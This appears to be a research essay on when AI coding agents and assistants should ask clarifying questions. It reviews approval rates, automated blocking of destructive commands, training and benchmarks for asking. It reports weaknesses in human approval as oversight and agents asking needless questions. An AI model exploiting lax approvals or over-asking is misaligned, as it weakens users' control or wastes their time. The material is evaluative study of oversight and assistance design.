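Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons on each side, as classified by Claude itself:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
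| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 7% of interruptions came from people who wanted to do the next step themselves. Far more came from people trying to get a better result. These users seem to value control mainly as a means to an end, whereas some joystick users valued it for its own sake.

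Newer figures suggest that approving single actions gives people less control than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so this figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. An experiment provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

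The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In the experiment, this program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the other 11% would still have gone through.

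Such a check is better at preventing damage than at catching a misreading. It might stop an agent from deleting 34 drafts, but it would be unlikely to stop one from archiving drafts the user wanted deleted.

Users were much more critical of plans than of single actions, and rejected 39% of the plans. This may be partly because people who ask for a plan already intend to be involved. A plan also contains more to disagree with. A plan that begins "Archive all drafts" leads users to consider whether the files should move at all, whereas forty separate requests to move a file do not.

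### How much control an approval gives

A user's actual control over a mistake depends on whether they notice it and whether they can still do something about it. Multiplying the probabilities of these gives a rough measure. An approval request always comes before the action, so a user who notices a mistake can always stop it. If users notice 14% of bad actions, as the testers did, approvals prevent 14% of them. Suppose a user who looks through the finished folder notices half of the mistakes and can reverse 90% of those. Undo then repairs 45% of the mistakes, about three times as many, although it comes later and probably feels like less control.

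Undo can't restore drafts that the agent has permanently deleted, which is a reason to save approval requests for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about four times in 500 actions. The user might read so few requests, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. For deletions that matter, the agent also needs a backup or an automatic check.

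### When the user wants to be somewhere else

The robot experiments don't settle how much control people want over work they have delegated. Their participants had come to a laboratory to operate a robot, and in Collier and colleagues' study the arm stopped whenever they let go of the joystick. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a folder may want to do something else while it works. None of these studies compared people who wanted to take part in a task with people who wanted to delegate it.

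The second group seems to want much less control over the steps. One feeding participant asked for a single command, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, despite the risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with an approval for every action, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". If the user leaves for three hours and the first request appears after two minutes, the agent does nothing until the user returns.

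These people still care about the outcome, and probably about a few particular decisions, as the feeding participant cared about speed. But they aren't watching the work, so they can't interrupt it. They have to exercise control before it starts and after it ends.

For the folder, the agent could show its plan while the user is still at the keyboard and ask whether anyone needs the drafts. If the user has already gone, it can move the drafts to an archive, finish the rest of the work, and leave only the deletion for the user to decide on when they return. A user who enjoys sorting old files, or who wants to reread the drafts before deleting them, would need a different default, and the agent can't infer that from the words "Clean up the project folder".

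## Training and testing an assistant that asks

A user who wants to reread the old drafts before losing them could say so in a few words if the assistant asked. Assistants usually don't ask, perhaps partly because of how developers train them.

### Why assistants guess

When developers train a language model on people's ratings, a rater sees the conversation so far and marks the best of a few candidate replies. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, conjecture that this teaches models to guess. A question helps only in a later turn, which the rater never sees, so even a wrong or long-winded answer can look more helpful than a question.

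In the folder example without a backup, archiving is worth 8.6 and asking first is worth 9. A rater who judges only the first reply subtracts 1 for the interruption but gives the question no credit for the good result that follows. The question therefore scores −1, and training makes the model less likely to ask.

Neither hindsight optimization nor training on single replies gives information any value, but the two lead to opposite errors. A robot that plans by hindsight optimization waits for an answer that may never come, while a model trained on single replies answers at once, as if there were no later step.

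Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests from public chat logs, and it labelled more than 23% as lacking information needed for a good answer. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly. In a simulated film-recommendation task, asking a few questions first led to recommendations that met more of the user's wishes. The results show that GPT-4's guessing led to worse answers, but not that ratings caused the guessing, because the researchers didn't train models on different kinds of ratings.

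Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Dynamics* that some coding agents rarely used their built-in tool for asking questions. This was sometimes because the software around the model discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code.

### Judging a reply by what follows

One remedy is to score a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) start with factual questions for which several people have each given the answer they would expect. Each answer stands for one user. When the model asks a clarifying question, a simulated version of each user replies, and the model then answers the original question. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected.

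Suppose five people ask who won the football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three people. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all five, so training favours that question. Asking which year they mean might still satisfy only three, the same number as the direct answer. Training favours the direct answer when the two tie, which keeps the model from learning to ask needlessly.

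The researchers compared these labels with those of a reward model, a program that predicts ratings, which others had trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The models asked a question every time, so the comparison tested only which questions they learned to ask. With three small models, the labels based on later turns led to answers that scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher out of 100 than the reward model's labels did.

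The simulated user may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. It knew the correct answer, unlike someone who asks a factual question because they want to know. Zhang and colleagues counted replies that contained the answer as failures, but a reply can strongly hint at the answer without containing it. This might explain why clarification also helped with unambiguous questions, where Llama 2 scored 38.3 with it and 25.4 without.

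Learning when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it scored 24.3. A rule that chose at random but asked equally often scored 23.4.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer conversations. Their method simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and then scores the whole conversation:

reward = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

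A language model rates the interactivity from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for each token that the user reads or writes. If λ is 0.0002, a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses 0.2 points. The penalty stops growing at 5,000 tokens, so further questions add nothing to it.

The most direct evidence for the conjecture about single replies comes from one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons. On a document-writing task, they kept the parts of the reward the same and changed only how many future turns they simulated. Models trained with one to three future turns did better than a model whose reward depended on the immediate reply alone.

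Training also helped more than instructions did. A prompt that encouraged questions raised a small model's success on coding problems from 9.3% to 11.0%, while one version of the training raised it to 13.0%. With only the prompt, the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It also offered more suggestions than the ordinary assistants, so its questions may account for only part of the improvement.

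### Telling the model what a question costs

Berant and colleagues train an assistant through self-play, with one model playing the user and another playing the assistant. The assistant's prompt includes the penalty for each question and each word. They generate many conversations for each request and compare sequences of actions, such as answering directly or asking first.

The method finds the sequence with the highest average reward across all meanings of the request, then trains the assistant on the best conversations that follow it. Averaging prevents the assistant from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right.

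The table shows the average reward on ambiguous questions, over a range of penalties.

| Assistant | General knowledge | Financial documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, penalties in the prompt | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Same, with written reasoning first | −20.1 | 33.0 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always asks one question | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Trained with self-play | **6.6** | **54.3** |

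Telling an untrained model the penalties worked worse than always answering directly. On general-knowledge questions, the untrained model even asked more often when the penalty for asking rose. The trained model asked less as the penalty rose, and it adjusted to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

Someone still has to choose the numbers. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback but leave this to future work.

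### Planning with a hidden goal

AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' method for their Minecraft game, also plans while it helps. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, what the player will do next, and which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house. A search program then uses these estimates to simulate sequences of actions before choosing what to do.

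AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do about it. Standard reinforcement learning had to learn both from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

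Sixteen people then built a house five times each, once for practice and once under each of four conditions, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

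AssistanceZero doesn't ask questions in words, because the player reveals the goal by building, much as a joystick user reveals it by steering. The experiment therefore supports planning with a belief about the goal, but it doesn't test whether such planning produces good questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the approach could work for language models. Each message would be an action, and a written description of the task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the result against the description. The assistant would benefit from asking, and fooling the user wouldn't improve its score. CollabLLM's training already resembles this plan, although its model doesn't keep a separate estimate of the goal.

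In the Minecraft experiments, the assistant's performance also depended heavily on the simulated person it trained with. Simulated players trained only to maximize reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants that trained with these unrealistically fast players did worst when paired with other simulated players. The best training partner imitated recordings of real people and added some planning.

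### What a score should include

An assistant can succeed at more tasks by asking about everything, or ask less by guessing, so a test needs to count both successes and questions, and check whether the questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues measure blocker recall, the share of missing facts that the agent resolves, and ask precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. If a task lacks ten facts and an agent asks three questions that each resolve one of them and a fourth that is irrelevant, its precision is 75% but its recall is 30%.

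An agent can achieve a high success rate by guessing. Many agent tests report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that picks at random between two equally likely readings of a request would pass 87.5% of the time, but with a user's only folder it gets one attempt and a 50% chance of choosing the right reading.

Success rates also count all failures equally. In the folder example, permanently deleting drafts that the user wanted to keep changes the value of the result from 10 to −40. One such mistake in 50 tasks loses as much value as asking a question in every task, but it lowers the success rate by only two percentage points.

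Finally, a test should record the time people spend reading and answering questions, checking the result and fixing mistakes, because some questions take much more effort than others.

### Clear requests with details removed

Most tests of whether agents ask for clarification start with a clear task and remove some information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Coding agents then worked with the full description, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user who knew the rest. In the third setting, the prompt required the agents to ask questions, because they rarely did otherwise.

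Asking questions raised success by up to 74% over working from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Some agents wasted the answers they got. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway.

Agents also struggled to tell whether a description was complete. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. But vague problem reports written by real people contained more technical detail than the shortened ones, so the test may exaggerate how much agents gain from asking.

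Removing a detail doesn't always make a request unclear, because the agent may be able to find or guess it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents attempt each altered task several times. A missing detail counted as critical if the agents always failed and harmless if they always succeeded. A good agent shouldn't ask about a harmless detail. The researchers also discarded changes that produced a different but valid task, such as turning "find users aged 18 to 34" into "find all users".

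The final set has 285 variants of long tasks from three existing tests. In 121 of them the missing detail was critical, in 94 the results varied, and in 70 it was harmless.

On the 100 variants that involved software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time without asking and 78% when it could ask, compared with 100% on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 asked about 480. On the coding variants, GPT-5.2 asked often and gained 22 points, while Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing, although it had the highest success rate without asking.

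Pu and colleagues also varied what Sonnet's prompt said about the user's availability. The last column shows how much asking raised the average share of each task that Sonnet completed.

| User, according to the prompt | Questions | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very busy, shouldn't be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 23.8 |
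| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Each extra question added about 0.11 points between 124 and 186 questions, but only about 0.03 between 186 and 266. Sonnet therefore seems to have dropped many of its less useful questions first when the user was busy. This is more encouraging than the result for the small untrained model that misread numerical penalties. A stronger model may need only a sentence about the user's situation, although nobody has compared such a sentence with a numerical penalty on the same model.

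### Asking more often isn't enough

Trinh and colleagues' earlier test, HiL-Bench, also uses coding tasks with missing information. Measured by pass@3, agents solved 80–90% of the tasks when they had all the facts, but at most about 30% when they had to ask a person for some of them.

*HiL-Dynamics* tested newer agents on these tasks, first as their developers supply them and then with detailed guidance on asking questions and an extra tool for doing so. Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15%.

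The two agents also responded to different instructions. Telling Codex that it must ask or fail the task raised its average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions. Claude Code responded more when the researchers no longer let it skip questions whose answers it could infer from existing code.

Even with the best instructions, all the agents did much worse than when they had every fact from the start. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness was failing to notice missing information, not asking badly. In LHAW, by contrast, a language model reviewing the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. An instruction to ask more could therefore help one agent and make another more annoying.

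### Decisive facts and their look-alikes

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test whether agents ask about the right things. Their test, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts or routing delivery vans. The agent has a request and incomplete records, and a person or simulated user knows the missing facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, then calculates how much each fact matters.

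The value of a fact is how much even the safest plan could lose if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. In a task about mixing sweets, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so learning that price has no value once the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so learning it has a value of 0.093.

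Many of the facts that affect the best plan are paired with a similar fact that doesn't. For example, in a task with two vehicles, the first must be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, so an agent that thinks about its plan should ask about that vehicle first.

The table shows results for four recent models. A loss of 0 means the first plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 usually means nobody could carry it out.

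| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Look-alikes learned | Loss, first plan | Loss with all facts supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks. The models learned decisive facts only slightly more often than look-alike facts. This difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

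The test is harder than many real conversations because the user answers only questions about a specific object. "Is anything different today?" reveals nothing, though a real dispatcher might well reply that one driver has to leave early. This restriction prevents an agent from getting every fact with one question, but it also means the scores can't measure how useful a good open question would be.

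The results suggest that training should reward questions according to whether the answer changes the decision. Tang and colleagues propose using the solver to rank possible questions. *Asking What Matters* applies a similar idea to software tasks, where no solver can calculate the value of a fact. It measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success and bases the training reward on those measurements.

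### People explain less than simulated users

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user in 22 of the tasks. The participants wrote 321 replies in 79 sessions, all with DeepSeek's model as the agent. The researchers compared these replies with those of an ordinary simulated user and one they had adjusted to behave more like the participants.

| | People | Ordinary simulated user | Adjusted simulated user |
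| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

After a wrong plan, people often wrote only that it was wrong, even though they had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan. The answering rule may have made them less forthcoming, but the simulated user followed the same rule and almost always supplied the fact.

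This matters for an assistant that acts first and relies on corrections. If the user says "That's wrong", the assistant knows to stop, but not whether to restore the drafts, move them elsewhere or delete different ones. An assistant trained with a user who always explains the mistake may learn to rely too heavily on corrections.

The final plans were slightly worse with people than with the ordinary simulated user, but the difference was within the margin of error. With people, 33% of first plans were unworkable, compared with 48% with the ordinary simulated user, possibly because people mentioned slightly more facts per reply. Replacing the ordinary simulated user with the adjusted one raised some of DeepSeek's scores and lowered others.

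Checking replies one at a time doesn't reveal such differences. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged whether a person might have given each of the simulated user's replies, and rejected only 4 of 312. But a simulated user can give plausible replies every time and still be far more helpful than most people.

Other researchers now design simulated users to be less cooperative. The instructions in *MultiVerse* (2026) describe a "lazy, passive" user who should "prefer silence or a short acknowledgement over speaking up" when it isn't clear whether to correct the agent. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes users who let an agent's wrong assumption stand.

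Passive simulated users help find weaknesses, but a developer still needs recordings of real people to know how often users are passive. Two users may be equally terse, one because it is busy and the other because it hasn't noticed the mistake, and an assistant should respond to them differently.

### Letting each person try every assistant

In many of the robot studies, each person used every method in turn. This reduces the effect of differences between people, such as how patient they are or how well they type, and it lets participants say which method they prefer. The participants in Ask2Decide all worked with a single agent, so their sessions can't show which way of asking they would prefer.

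A similar test for language assistants could compare four versions of one model with the same tools:

- **A** acts on the most likely reading.
- **B** asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold.
- **C** asks when the answer is worth more than the interruption.
- **D** does the reversible work first and leaves the remaining decisions for the user.

Laidlaw and colleagues could have people build the same house repeatedly because the goal was visible on the screen. Repeating a request to an assistant would bias the comparison, because someone who has just answered a question about the March release would probably mention it in the next request. Each participant should therefore bring four different jobs of similar size, such as a project folder, a photo collection, a mailbox and a set of notes. The assistants would work on copies so that participants don't lose any data.

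The order matters too, because an assistant that asks a lot may seem worse right after one that never asks. Across the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each assistant comes first once and directly follows each of the others once. The researchers would assign a quarter of the participants to each order and rotate the jobs separately.

While the assistant works, participants would proofread a text in another window. The proofreading time they lose would measure the interruption better than the number of questions. In half of the jobs they could watch the assistant, and in the other half they would leave the room for twenty minutes. This would show whether the same assistant is best both for someone at the keyboard and for someone who is away.

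The researchers should wait until after each job to ask people what they wanted, because writing down every wish in advance would make people think of details they normally leave out. The people could go through a random sample of files and say what should have happened to each one. They should do this before rating the assistant, so that they don't rate it highly because they missed a mistake.

The researchers could judge whether a question was relevant by rerunning the assistant from the same point with different answers. If every plausible answer leads to the same actions, the question only took up the user's time. They would also record permanent losses, time spent on repairs, and how much control people felt they had.

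Forty-eight participants would give a good chance of detecting a difference of a little over 0.4 standard deviations between two assistants. That is enough to compare preferences and time, but not to measure rare harm. If one assistant wrongly deletes something important in 2% of jobs, the study would probably include only one case. To measure that risk, developers would need thousands of simulated runs with users who sometimes fail to notice or explain a mistake.

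A single session also can't show whether people get tired of questions or learn to write clearer requests. To find out, researchers would need some participants to use the same assistant for their own work for several weeks.
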